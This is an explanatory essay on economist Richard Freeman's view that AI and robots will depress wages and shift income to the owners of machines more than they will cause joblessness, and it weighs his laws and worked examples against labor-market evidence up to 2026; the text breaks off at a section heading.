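# Richard Freeman on AI: Lost Jobs or Unequal Gains

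## What Freeman claims about jobs, wages and ownership

Richard B. Freeman, an American labor economist at Harvard University, has argued since 2014 that artificial intelligence (AI) and robots threaten workers' pay more than employment. He expects people to keep finding jobs but fears that wages will stagnate or fall while a growing share of national income goes to the few who own the machines.

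Freeman's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists earlier books on subjects that feed into this argument: *What Do Unions Do?* (1984, with James Medoff), *Can Labor Standards Improve Under Globalization?* (2003, with Kimberly Ann Elliott) and *The Citizen's Share* (2013, with Joseph Blasi and Douglas Kruse). *The Citizen's Share* is about employee ownership, a term Freeman uses broadly for any arrangement that gives workers shares in their firm or part of its profits. He coined the name "Great Doubling" for the entry of China, India and the former Soviet bloc into the world labor market.

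In *Who owns the robots rules the world*, Freeman (2014) uses "robot" broadly to mean any machinery, from computers to AI programs, that is a good substitute for work people now do. By this definition, a search engine that saves a professor the cost of a research assistant is a robot.

### Jobs, wages and the labor share

Technological unemployment occurs when machines replace workers faster than those workers find other work. The labor share is the fraction of national income that goes to wages, salaries and benefits. The rest is the capital share, which people receive as capital income (profits, dividends, interest and rent). The elasticity of substitution measures how readily firms replace one input with another when the inputs' relative cost changes. If machines become 10 percent cheaper relative to workers and firms respond by using about 20 percent more machines per worker, the elasticity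 is about 2. If they use only 5 percent more, it is about 0.5.

Jobs, wages and the labor share can move separately. Suppose an economy produces output worth 100 and its workers earn 60 in total. New machines raise output to 150, total pay rises to 66, and firms lay nobody off, so the unemployment rate stays the same. With prices unchanged, the average worker earns 10 percent more. But the labor share has dropped from 60 percent to 44 percent (66 divided by 150), and capital income has more than doubled, from 40 to 84.

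The labor share equals average pay divided by output per worker, so it falls whenever productivity grows faster than pay. Here productivity grew by 50 percent and pay by 10 percent. Jobs can also disappear without changing the labor share. If firms dismissed a tenth of the original workforce, kept output at 100 and divided the same 60 among the remaining workers, average pay would rise by 11 percent and the labor share would stay at 60 percent.

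Freeman fears a worse outcome than the first case, in which workers gained a little. If total pay fell to 54 while output rose to 150, everyone would still have a job, but wages would be 10 percent lower and the labor share would be 36 percent. His argument makes one claim about how income is divided and another about the level of pay. These need separate evidence because a falling labor share does not by itself show that wages are falling.

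### His statements from 2014 to 2024

Freeman wrote the 2014 article for IZA World of Labor, an online series in which a research institute in Bonn summarizes labor economics for policymakers. Many advanced countries still had high unemployment four years into the recovery from the financial crisis, and some commentators blamed robots. Freeman largely accepted other economists' view that, because of comparative advantage, people will find work even if machines are better at everything, by doing the jobs where the machines' lead is smallest. But he argued that if robots took the well-paid jobs and left the rest to humans, people who live from their labor would become poorer.

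Freeman concluded that the problem is the owners of the machines receiving the vast bulk of the benefits, "not workers losing jobs to machines." This conclusion depends on his assumptions that capital's share and inequality would keep rising and that AI would keep advancing.

The 2015 revision of *Who owns the robots rules the world* made a stronger claim about pay. The original had opened with the puzzle of persistent joblessness, to which Freeman added slow wage growth and continued inequality. He also added an "iron law" that the better machines can substitute for human skills, the stronger the downward pressure on the wages of people who do competing tasks. *Who Owns the Robot in Your Future Work Life?*, a short essay by Freeman from about the same time, set out three laws of a robotized labor market: robots become better substitutes for people, they become cheaper, and wages therefore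 fall in the occupations they enter.

Freeman's most quoted statement comes from a 2016 *Harvard Magazine* essay, *Harvard economist Richard Freeman on the risks of robotization of the economy*, in which he wrote that "the main thing to fear today is not joblessness". He feared instead that earnings would stagnate or fall as robots took over more of the high-productivity jobs, and that the machines' owners would receive a rising share of income. He also revised his laws, moving the pressure on wages into the second and making the third about ownership, which is still its subject.

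Freeman (2018) made the argument most fully in *Ownership When AI/Robots Do More of the Work*. He wrote that comparative advantage shifts attention from the number of jobs to wages and incomes. He accepted that workers whose skills complement the machines would earn more for a while, but argued that in the long run ever cheaper robots would affect the labor market as additional workers do and drive wages down. In the 2014 article he took a milder position, granting that the optimists' model fitted the historical record, in which real wages trended upward as the stock of capital grew.

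Six years later Huihui Yan, a doctoral student visiting Harvard Law School, interviewed Freeman about digital technology and the working class. In Yan and Freeman (2024), *Digital Capital, the Transformation of the Working Class*, he recalled that during the COVID-19 pandemic professionals and managers had worked safely from home, while many manual workers had lost their jobs or had to turn up in person. He thought AI might reverse this advantage. It could replace white-collar workers whose work is digital, while blue-collar workers might keep their jobs because AI and robots could not yet deal effectively with the physical world. He also updated his old slogan to "Who owns the AI and robots rules the world."

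In all of these texts, Freeman held that people would still have work and that ownership of the machines would determine who gained from them. His examples of the workers most at risk changed, however. In 2014 he wrote about professors who might lose their lecture courses to online videos, and in 2016 about the 4.1 million Americans who drove for a living and faced self-driving vehicles. His 2024 remark that office workers would be affected first seems to reverse the driving example, but the 2018 paper had already noted that machines were improving faster in the digital world than in the physical one. It also raised the question of whether jobs that consist of "walking, running, kicking a ball" would pay enough for a good living. The remark is therefore compatible with his theory, which predicts pressure on pay wherever machines become good substitutes for workers. His judgment about timing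 rests on robots' weakness at physical work, which may not last.

Freeman also became more favorable to unions. In 2014 he called broad ownership the only solution and doubted that unions would recover. By 2024 he described strong European-style unions as a workable second-best solution.

The October 2024 interview is Freeman's latest known statement on AI and work, so his published view predates the AI systems and labor-market data of 2025 and 2026. He was still involved with AI in July 2025, when his curriculum vitae listed him as an adviser on AI ethics to EUonAIR, a European university project. But the only 2025 paper among the recent publications on his Harvard page reports an experiment on team incentives.

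### Displacement without permanent joblessness

Freeman predicts that machines will take many jobs, even though his 2016 essay contains the phrase "not joblessness". In the same essay, he finds enough new in AI to justify worry about robotization's effect on jobs "at a massive scale". In a book chapter in *Employee and Citizen Ownership of Business Capital*, Freeman (2018) wrote of "the coming dominance of AI robots in the world of work". In the 2018 paper, he expected cheaper and better robots to reduce employment in every line of work where they undercut people, and to do so more strongly than past machines had.

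These predictions fit with his calm about joblessness because he expects people who lose their jobs to machines to move into the occupations that remain, which pushes down pay there too.

Freeman found little support in the official statistics when he wrote the 2018 paper. Output per worker had grown by about 1.2 percent a year from 2000 to 2017, much as it had in the previous three decades. Unemployment had fallen, and the share of the population in work had recovered from the Great Recession. Freeman acknowledged that none of this looked like a technological revolution, but he judged the technological evidence a better guide to the future than aggregate economic statistics and thought the worry justified.

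Freeman's technological evidence began with how quickly machines had overtaken people at demanding mental tasks. In 1997 an expert on the board game Go guessed that a computer might need a hundred years to beat the best humans, but Google's AlphaGo did it in 2016. The following year AlphaZero, given only the rules, reached superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi within 24 hours. Freeman answered the possible objection that workplaces are not board games and that each program does only one thing. He argued that employers could assemble a portfolio of single-purpose programs, one for each task, and that AlphaZero showed a single method could master several games.

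He also drew on a 2016 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers when machines would do various jobs better and more cheaply than people. The median answers were 2024 for translation, 2026 for high-school essays and 2053 for surgery. The median for all tasks was 45 years away. The researchers were too cautious about essays, since chatbots could write a passable school essay by the end of 2022.

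Freeman's trust in such evidence over the statistics was reasonable for predicting the direction of change. Aggregate figures describe what firms have already done with a technology, and he recalled how long American companies took to get visible productivity gains from computers. That history also makes the evidence a weaker guide to when change will happen. Freeman conceded that researchers know what their programs can do but know much less about when businesses will find them worth using.

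### The failed scares and the two camps

Freeman had to explain why anyone should worry this time, since by his own account earlier alarms had all proved false. He wrote in 2016 that such fears seem to arise whenever unemployment lasts a long time, and that they fade when the economy recovers.

The first of Freeman's three main cases comes from the Great Depression of the 1930s. Supporters of the technocracy movement wanted engineers to plan the economy instead of leaving it to markets, and as late as January 1940 President Franklin Roosevelt blamed unemployment on the country's failure to find jobs as fast as invention removed them. Demand then surged during the Second World War, and the surplus of workers became a shortage.

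In the early 1960s many Americans believed that automation was destroying thousands of jobs a week. The Kennedy administration looked into the link between productivity and employment, and President Lyndon Johnson later appointed a national commission to study it. The commission finished its assessment just as the labor market boomed. In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, published an analysis in which new technology raised wages in a well-functioning market economy, whether it saved labor or capital. He concluded that the "bogeyman of automation" used up "worrying capacity" that society needed for real problems.

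Jeremy Rifkin published *The End of Work* in 1995. The dot-com boom followed almost at once and raised the share of American adults with jobs to a record high.

Freeman accepts this history and distances himself from those who forecast a jobless future. He also criticizes economists who infer from the same history that markets will take care of everything, comparing their attitude to the "What, me worry?" of *Mad* magazine's mascot, Alfred E. Neuman. He objects that conditions were different when the earlier scares failed. In 2018 he argued that Simon's model suited a decade in which wages rose with productivity, inequality held steady or fell, and machines mostly replaced people in physically demanding work. Collective bargaining and the growth of pension funds helped pass the gains on to workers. Since then, labor's share of income has fallen, inequality has risen, unions have shrunk, and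 machines have begun to do mental work. Borrowing Simon's phrase, Freeman said that AI deserved considerable "worrying capacity" after all.

Freeman's 2014 article appeared during a spell of high unemployment, as the earlier scares had. His 2018 paper did not, and concerns about pay and ownership still apply when hiring picks up, so the old pattern seems to count less against that paper.

The American economist Dean Baker (2026), in *Will AI take all of our jobs?*, calls the fear of mass unemployment overblown and names Bill Gates and Elon Musk among those who hold it. He doubts that AI will bring a productivity boom. He adds that even rapid productivity growth need not eliminate jobs, since American productivity grew by roughly 3 percent a year from 1947 to 1973 while most people's wages and living standards rose rapidly. But he attributes that outcome to institutions and laws that promoted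 equality, which puts him closer to Freeman than to economists who trust the market alone. The two differ mainly over the technology, since Freeman expects machines good enough to undercut most human work and Baker does not.

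## Why Freeman expects work to remain but pay to suffer

Freeman expects work to remain because of comparative advantage. In his 2016 essay, he imagined a robot that is twice as efficient as a person at driving and 50 percent more efficient at picking blueberries. The robot is better at both jobs, yet output is highest when it drives and the person picks. If a person can provide one ride or pick one bucket in an hour, moving the robot from driving to picking for an hour adds 1.5 buckets but loses two rides. Replacing those rides takes two people away from picking for an hour, which means picking two fewer buckets, so the economy loses half a bucket overall.

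### Wages in the blueberry example

Freeman gave no prices, but hypothetical ones show what could happen to pay. If a robot-hour costs $12, a ride driven by robot costs $6 and a bucket of berries picked by robot costs $8. Employers will not pay a person more than $8 an hour, because robots would then be cheaper at both jobs. If people worked for less than $6, they would be cheaper at both, and employers would bid their wage up. At any wage between $6 and $8, people pick berries and robots drive. If the cost of a robot-hour falls to $6, the wage range falls to $3 to $4, so people still have work but at half the money wage.

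But prices have fallen too. A picker earning $7 an hour could buy one bucket at $7, or one and one-sixth rides at $6 each. After the change, the picker earns $3.50, a bucket costs $3.50 and a ride costs $3, so an hour's pay buys the same amount as before. In this simple economy, an hour's pay can never buy less than one ride or one bucket, because people could always drive or pick for themselves. Cheaper robots do not make workers poorer without some further assumption.

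One candidate is a scarce input that people and robots both need, such as land, energy or other capital. Suppose each berry field has room for one picker at a time, and fields are so scarce that a bucket still sells for $8 after the price of a robot-hour falls to $6. A robot picks $12 worth of berries in an hour, which leaves the landowner $6 after paying for the robot. A person picks only $8 worth, so the landowner will pay a person at most $2. People would earn more by driving for $3, which still buys a ride but only three-eighths of a bucket. They are now poorer in real terms, and the landowner collects the gain.

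Workers can also lose if they are worse at the tasks that remain. Suppose a driver earned $10 an hour before the robots came, when a bucket of berries cost $7. Once robots offer rides at $6, an hour's pay no longer buys a bucket, because the driver must accept $6 or pick berries, which would pay $3.50 to someone half as fast as the regular pickers.

Freeman wrote that nothing in economics guarantees displaced workers new jobs that pay as much as their old ones, or ensures that people will design cars while robots assemble them rather than the reverse. In the 2018 paper, he compared workers to a country in a trade model by Ralph Gomory and William Baumol. In that model, a country that invests in many industries can push its trading partner into fewer industries and make it worse off. Freeman thought a growing range of robots could do the same to human workers, though people might keep some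 valuable work by learning skills that complement the machines.

### Better and cheaper substitutes

Freeman expects the pressure on pay to grow because, under his first two laws, robots become better substitutes for workers (a higher elasticity of substitution) and cheaper ones. He supported the first law mainly with the widening range of occupations in which machines do human tasks, and the second with falling prices. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels estimated that robot prices in six developed economies fell by about half between 1990 and 2005, and to about a fifth of their 1990 level after adjusting for quality. Boston Consulting Group put the full cost of a robotic production system at $182,000 in 2005 and $133,000 in 2014.

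Freeman connected the two laws with a standard formula for how strongly employment responds to wages:

elasticity of labor demand = aη + (1 − a)σ

Here a is labor's share of costs, η measures how strongly customers respond to the product's price, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Suppose labor makes up 60 percent of costs and η is 1. If σ is 0.5, a 10 percent rise in wages reduces employment by about 8 percent. If σ is 2, it reduces employment by about 14 percent, so workers who are easier to replace have less room to ask for higher wages.

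The effect of cheaper robots is less certain, because they also lower product prices and so raise sales. In the same two-input model, with wages unchanged, a 10 percent fall in robot costs reduces employment by about 10 × (1 − a)(σ − η) percent. With the numbers above, employment falls by 4 percent when σ is 2 but rises by 2 percent when σ is 0.5. Freeman's second law therefore depends on his first, since cheaper robots reduce an industry's employment only if firms replace people with machines more readily than customers respond to lower prices.

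Herbert Simon's 1965 result that new technology raises wages holds as long as the supply of labor is less elastic than the supply of capital. Elasticity of supply is how much more of an input becomes available when its price rises. Suppose investors build machines whenever they can earn 5 percent a year, and an invention lifts the return to 10 percent. They build more machines, the machines need operators, and firms bid up wages until the return is back at 5 percent. Workers get the lasting gain because it is easier to increase the number of machines than the number of workers.

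In *Who owns the robots rules the world*, Freeman noted that the real return to capital has indeed been roughly constant over the long run. He wrote that Simon had turned Thomas Malthus upside down, who had argued in 1798 that population growth would keep workers poor. But Freeman objected that Simon treated all labor alike and ignored who owned the machines.

Freeman raised a more basic objection in 2018, when he argued that robots act as additional workers. Simon's machines raise wages because they need workers. But if a machine can replace a person almost perfectly, labor is no longer the scarce input, because factories can make more of it. Freeman thought this could seem to prove Malthus right after all, with cheap robots rather than babies adding to the supply of labor.

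However, an additional worker lowers wages only if other inputs don't grow in proportion, and in Simon's model investors would supply more of those too. Freeman therefore has to assume, as in the berry field, that land, energy or some kind of capital remains scarce, at least for a long time.

Gains can also be unequal when wages don't fall. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models an economy in which the elasticity of substitution between labor and AI capital is 2. A 10 percent increase in AI capital raises output by about 1.38 percent and wages by about 0.35 percent, so the labor share falls by about 1 percent. In this model the labor share falls whenever the elasticity exceeds 1, but wages start to fall at a separate threshold. Freeman's first law could therefore hold but produce only the milder of the two outcomes he feared.

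### The industrial-robot studies

When Freeman looked for evidence in 2018, he had four studies of industrial robots. The best known was a 2017 working paper by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which compared American commuting zones (areas where people live and work) from 1993 to 2007. Freeman reported that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points and wages by 0.25 to 0.5 percent.

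In the published version, *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo measured each area's exposure to robots by combining advances in robotics in each industry with the area's mix of industries. The most exposed areas had not followed a different trend before 1990. The final estimates were falls of 0.2 percentage points in employment and 0.42 percent in wages, both within the range Freeman gave. In an area with 100,000 adults, that means about 200 fewer people in work. Nationally, each robot replaced about 3.3 workers, according to Robohub's *How many jobs do robots really replace*.

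These results support Freeman's view on wages but fit less well with his view that joblessness is not the main danger. Comparative advantage implies that some work exists for everyone at some wage, but people may not find that work near home or within the 14 years the study covered.

German evidence fits his view of jobs better. Freeman described a 2017 study by Wolfgang Dauth and co-authors as a comparison of German states, but it compared local labor markets. He reported lower wages and no clear effect on total employment. *Adjusting to Robots* (Dauth, Suedekum and Woessner, 2018), a later version, covered 1994 to 2014 and again found no effect on total employment, because job gains in business services offset losses in manufacturing. According to the University of Konstanz's notice of the published article, *Arbeitsmärkte in Zeiten von Robotertechnik* ("Labor markets in times of robot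 technology"), young people entering the workforce bore most of the burden, while existing employees had more stable jobs and often moved to new and better tasks in the same plant.

In a 2015 paper, Graetz and Michaels compared industries across 17 countries. Freeman reports they found that productivity and wages grew faster in industries that added more robots, and that low-skilled workers lost some hours but total employment did not change. The fourth study, a Harvard College thesis by Nan Chen, linked robots to lower wages in routine American occupations and, more weakly, to lower employment.

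Freeman noticed that the wage results conflicted and suggested studying why. They may conflict partly because the studies compared different things. An industry that becomes more productive can pay its remaining staff more, while the people it no longer hires compete for other jobs in the same town. A comparison of industries would capture the higher pay but miss much of the loss elsewhere in the town.

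### Could pay collapse, or will new work appear?

Some economists think Freeman is too relaxed about jobs. Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia has argued that machines could eventually replace labor almost entirely and that wages could fall below what people need to live on. This could happen in the blueberry example. If a robot-hour cost 60 cents, people would earn between 30 and 40 cents an hour. That would be enough to live on if everything else became equally cheap, but not if food and housing depended on scarce land.

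Low pay can also turn into joblessness well before that point. If the market wage is between $3 and $4 but the legal minimum is $5, robots are cheaper than people at both driving and picking. Freeman's distinction between lost jobs and lost pay holds only while the wage that would keep people employed is legal and enough to live on.

In a model from *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), workers whom AI can replace perfectly earn a wage equal to the price of AI, so their pay falls as AI improves. In one case their wage eventually stabilizes as a share of national output and begins to rise again, but it keeps falling if these workers cannot move into AI production. Workers who complement AI gain throughout, whereas Freeman expected their gains to be temporary.

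David Autor, a labor economist at MIT, is more optimistic. "Technology automates, it complements and it creates new expertise and new work," he said in a June 2026 panel discussion that MIT News reported in *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming*. He does not expect human judgment, empathy and know-how to lose their economic value. History strongly supports this view. *Cheaper AI, More Informality* (2026) cites evidence from census records that most current employment is in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

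Freeman anticipated the objection that AI might create new occupations. He agreed that it might, but argued that the better these occupations paid, the more reason firms would have to automate them. The disagreement is therefore about whether people can invent valuable new tasks faster than firms automate them. If they can, wages can keep rising indefinitely. Past machines were specialized and hard to adapt to other tasks, which gave workers time before new tasks were automated. A general-purpose AI system might learn a new task as soon as it appears, but the record since 1940 is not enough to determine whether it will.

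### Evidence on AI from 2025 and 2026

Factories employed less than 9 percent of American nonfarm workers when Freeman wrote, so the robot studies left out most of the economy. Generative AI has since given economists a chance to study office work.

The most prominent American study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), uses payroll records from ADP, the country's largest payroll software provider. It reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 percent relative to less exposed occupations, after controlling for shocks to their firms. The August 2026 revision covers millions of workers and extends the data to June 2026. It reports that young workers' employment in exposed occupations is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. Experienced workers have no comparable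 gap, and there is no sign of job losses across the whole economy.

The 16 and 19 percent figures come from different measures, so they do not form a trend. In *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, 冷眸 (2026) reports that the gap on the newer measure was 15 percent in July 2025. 冷眸 adds that results that control for firms' overall hiring vary with the choice of model. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors call their findings descriptive, not causal. The gap shrinks when they control for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI.

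Firms adjusted by hiring fewer young people and leaving base pay largely alone. This is the most important detail for Freeman's argument, because it is the opposite of what "not joblessness" would suggest. The difference may be a matter of timing, since employers find it easier to leave a vacancy unfilled than to cut the pay of current staff.

European studies raise doubts about whether AI is the cause. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they ruled out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2 percent. Early-career employment in exposed occupations had declined in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. Comparing workplaces is a stronger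 test than comparing occupations because it separates firms that adopted AI from those that did not. But the records end in December 2024, before AI could do long tasks on its own.

The Danish survey also partly supports Autor. About 17 percent of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks where employers encouraged them to use the tools, compared with about 8 percent where employers did not. Many of these tasks involved checking AI output or fitting AI into existing work. Better AI could remove the need for some of them, as Freeman would predict.

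French data from late 2022 onward look similar. In *Generative AI*, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people fell more in exposed occupations. Fewer contracts also ended, and firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from other firms in total employment.

The result closest to Freeman's prediction comes from the asset manager Apollo. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, combined records of how people use Anthropic's Claude with data on 321 American occupations from 2015 to 2025. Real wage growth fell by 6.7 percent in the high-use occupations after 2023, and employment did not detectably change. The decline was 10.7 percent in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations and was not significant among top earners.

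*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) makes a similar comparison, and its results are a reason for caution. It also finds that wages grew more slowly in exposed occupations, by 6.53 percentage points for each unit of exposure. But the same calculation for 2015 to 2019, before generative AI, gives 3.86 points, so more than half of the apparent effect reflects an older pattern.

Other studies find gains. Broady, Dunson and Barr found in *Rethinking Automation Risk* (2026) that employment and wages grew between 2019 and 2024 in American occupations where AI was highly applicable. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites work by Johnston and Makridis in which employment and total pay rose on average in sectors more exposed to AI but fell where AI directly replaced workers. Freeman's theory predicts this difference, but it also predicts that direct replacement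 will become more common.

Direct replacement is easiest to see among freelancers, because firms can stop buying their work at any time. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) used data from Ramp, a company that manages business spending. Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the share of client firms' spending that went to online freelance marketplaces fell from 0.66 to 0.14 percent, while the share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 percent. The firms that had relied most on freelancers added only $0.03 of AI spending for each dollar they cut from the marketplaces, compared with $0.30 for moderately reliant firms.

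By those numbers, the substitutes appear very cheap, as Freeman's second law requires. The numbers probably overstate the saving, because Stevens could not observe the cost of engineers and infrastructure, and the most reliant firms' freelance spending had been unusually high in late 2021. The data also measure firms' spending rather than freelancers' rates.

National figures are consistent with both slower hiring and continued employment. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November 2026 report that puts American white-collar employment 1.5 million jobs below its pre-pandemic trend. White-collar jobs have fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million. The report's researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

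Yet Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, even after counting those who wanted a job but were not looking. The two findings are compatible if graduates who cannot enter exposed occupations take other work, as Freeman predicted. Whether this movement lowers pay depends on what those graduates now earn, which payroll data on people hired in exposed occupations do not cover.

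## Why the gains would go to the owners of machines

If machines hold down pay, the income that workers lose goes to someone else. Freeman's third law is about who receives it.

### Two versions of the third law

In 2016 Freeman stated the law as a forecast. In *What You Gonna Do When the Robot Does the Job Better*, an essay from the week AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, he predicted that robots' share of income would increase over time. In the *Harvard Magazine* version, income would come increasingly from owning robots and other capital rather than from human labor. By 2018 he had made the law conditional, writing that the effect of AI and robots on incomes "depends on who owns the technologies."

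The conditional claim is easier to defend than the forecast, which would be wrong if labor's share stopped falling, for instance because machines turned out to be poor substitutes for people. Even if robots generated only 5 percent of national income, that 5 percent would still go to their owners.

But the safer claim also predicts less. It would hold in a society where everyone owned an equal part of the machines and nobody was worse off. To show there is a danger, Freeman must also establish that machines would earn a large share of income and that few people would own them. In the 2018 paper, he kept the forecast as a conditional premise that income would shift from workers to machines to the extent that robots became cheaper substitutes and no new well-paid jobs appeared that were hard for robots to do.

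### A robot that earns your old pay

Freeman supported the conditional claim with a thought experiment in *Who owns the robots rules the world*, in which a robot mimics your work well enough to replace you and earn what you earn now. If you own the robot, you keep your income and have your time free for leisure or other work. If someone else owns it, they collect your old earnings and you have to look for a new job at lower pay.

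Suppose a robot takes over your job, which pays $50,000 a year, and the next best job pays $30,000. If you own the robot and take the second job, you receive $80,000. If someone else owns the robot, you receive $30,000 and the owner receives $50,000. The total is $80,000 either way, so the technology alone does not determine whether you gain or lose.

The experiment assumes that the robot keeps earning $50,000. Freeman's second law, that robots become cheaper, is a reason to doubt this. If anyone can buy an identical robot and run it for $5,000 a year, competition will push the price of the work down toward $5,000. You lose your old pay no matter who owns the robot, the owner earns little beyond the robot's cost, and most of the gain goes to customers. In *Who Owns the Robot in Your Future Work Life?*, cheaper driverless cars similarly reduce both cab fares and the driver's income. Freeman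 named the owners of the cab, AI and sensor companies as the winners, but passengers would gain too.

Owners keep their gains only if they control something that rivals cannot cheaply copy. One of Freeman's examples is a recorded lecture, which costs almost nothing to reproduce, so its value to an owner depends on property rights. In his interview with Yan, Freeman pointed out that Uber drivers own their cars but no part of the platform, and that companies' value lies increasingly in knowledge encoded in algorithms. "Owning the robots" therefore has to mean owning the software, patents, data or platforms that remain scarce. A worker who owned only a cheap robot could, like an Uber driver, have no share in these.

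The timing of ownership also matters. If investors expect a robot to earn $50,000 a year indefinitely and want a 5 percent return, they will pay about $1 million for it. A worker who borrowed $1 million at 5 percent to buy the robot would owe all of its earnings in interest. Ownership protects people who hold shares before the price reflects the gains, or who receive shares as part of their pay.

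### Labor's share and the concentration of wealth

Freeman's evidence for the forecast came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Between 1990 and 2009, labor's share of national income fell in 26 of 30 member countries, including the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and France.

The American labor share has since fallen further, to a record low of 52.8 percent in the spring of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Fortune (2026) had reported 53.8 percent for the third quarter of 2025, then the lowest figure since the series began in 1947. The newsletter Popular Information gives 63.9 percent for the first quarter of 2000, about 11 points above the 2026 low, though later revisions may make that gap inexact. The share for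 the business sector was still falling in the third quarter of 2026, at an annual rate of 2.9 percent, according to the St. Louis Federal Reserve's online database, FRED, in its series *Business Sector*.

The Commerce Department's measure is also at a low. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that pay and benefits are on course to make up less than half of gross domestic income for the year, which has not happened in any other year since 1929.

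The size of the decline depends on how statisticians treat the self-employed. A plumber with her own business earns one income that combines pay for her work with a return on her van and tools, so any labor share for "all workers" has to estimate the split. A series limited to the employees of corporations avoids this problem. In FRED's *Nonfinancial Corporations Sector*, the employees' share fell by 0.7 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2025. In FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector*, which covers all workers, the quarterly changes over the same year compound to a fall of about 1.4 percent. (Both figures are percentages of the share itself, not percentage points.) The two series also cover different businesses, so self-employment may explain only part of the difference.

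Executive pay, by contrast, can hide part of the fall in labor's share. Official statistics count much of executives' stock grants and options as labor income, although their value depends on profits and share prices. Freeman wrote that labor's share had fallen "exceptionally sharply" when such pay is excluded, but he gave no figure. If total pay fell from 62 to 60 percent of income while executives' stock pay rose from 1 to 3 percent, the official share would drop by 2 points, but the share excluding that stock pay would drop by 4. He acknowledged that boards might raise executives' salaries if they could not pay them in shares, but thought it telling that the most powerful people in a corporation prefer to be paid as owners.

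None of these figures isolates the effect of AI. Much of the American decline came before generative AI, and the decline is less uniform across countries than Freeman's count suggests. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) cites official figures in which the American share fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019. But in the 11 other industrialized countries it studied, the share rose by an average of 0.06 percent a year between 1995 and 2021. Those countries include Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and France, all of which Freeman lists as having declined. The two results cover different periods and use different data, so both can be right, but together they do not show a steady decline across rich countries.

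In his 2014 article, Freeman argued that differences in skill-related technology explain little about why some advanced countries are more unequal than others, since they all have access to the same machines. By the same reasoning, if labor's share of income falls much further in the United States than in other advanced countries, something besides technology, such as weak unions or exposure to trade, is probably involved.

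His other premise, that few people own the machines, has stronger support. He wrote in 2018 that the wealthiest 1 percent of Americans held 35 percent of all wealth, about three times the share of labor income that went to the top 1 percent of earners. His sources date from 2011 to 2013, before the AI boom. If capital income is divided the same way as wealth, then for every $100 that moves from pay to capital, the top 1 percent of earners lose about $12 and the wealthiest 1 percent gain $35.

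The other $65 goes to less wealthy owners, including people who hold shares through a pension. Freeman put pension funds' share of American corporate stock at just over 35 percent. His image of a new feudalism, with a few overlords and many serfs, therefore exaggerates how concentrated ownership is now. Still, many workers own too little to make up for a serious loss of pay.

### Can pay rise while labor's share falls?

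A falling labor share harms workers only if output does not grow enough to compensate. Autor and Kausik wrote the average wage as

w = λ(Y/L)

where λ is labor's share and Y/L is output per hour of work. Automation that lowers λ reduces the wage directly, but it may also raise output per hour. If labor's share drops by 1 percent, from 60 to 59.4, the average wage rises as long as output per hour grows by slightly more than 1 percent. The authors proved that, in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labor share that gives the highest wage depends only on the capital-labor ratio, the amount of capital per unit of labor. Above that level, a lower share means higher pay.

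They fitted a standard production function to American data from 1954 to 2019 and to pooled data on the other 11 countries from 1995 onward. They concluded that in all 12 countries labor's share was too high to maximize wages. In the United States, a 1 percent fall in the share would raise the average wage by about 2.4 percent. They also attributed about 16 percent of the growth in American real wages since 1954 to the falling labor share, and most of the rest to better technology and more capital per worker.

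The theorem is more secure than the estimate, which depends heavily on the units of measurement. In the paper's production function, labor's share has no effect on output when there is exactly one unit of capital per hour of work, and for the United States that unit is a dollar. Apart from a correction term that is small in the American case, a 1 percent fall in labor's share changes the wage by λ ln(k) − 1 percent, where λ is labor's share and k is capital per hour. With a labor share of 0.6 and $250 of capital per hour, the wage rises by 2.3 percent. If the same capital is measured in thousands of dollars, k becomes 0.25 and, with everything else held fixed, the wage falls by 1.8 percent, even though the economy is the same. The paper shows that automation can lower labor's share and raise pay, but it is weak evidence that this would happen in all 12 countries.

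The data also come from a period when machines were fairly poor substitutes for people. Autor and Kausik estimated the US elasticity of substitution between capital and labor at 0.92, and Freeman predicts in his first law that AI will raise it. If he is right, past relationships between capital and wages may not last.

The two economists mostly agree with Freeman about the division of income. They warn that a lower labor share necessarily increases inequality because people own unequal amounts of capital, and that wages could fall in some sectors even as the average rises. They also fear political damage, and compare an economy with concentrated capital to mineral-rich countries ruled by monarchs or oligarchs. Their counterexample is Norway, a democracy that invests its oil revenue in a public fund.

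Their optimism about wages also depends on markets being competitive. They expect wages to fall too if labor's share falls because companies have gained market power, with no gain in productivity to offset the loss.

### Employer power, the direction of AI and economic growth

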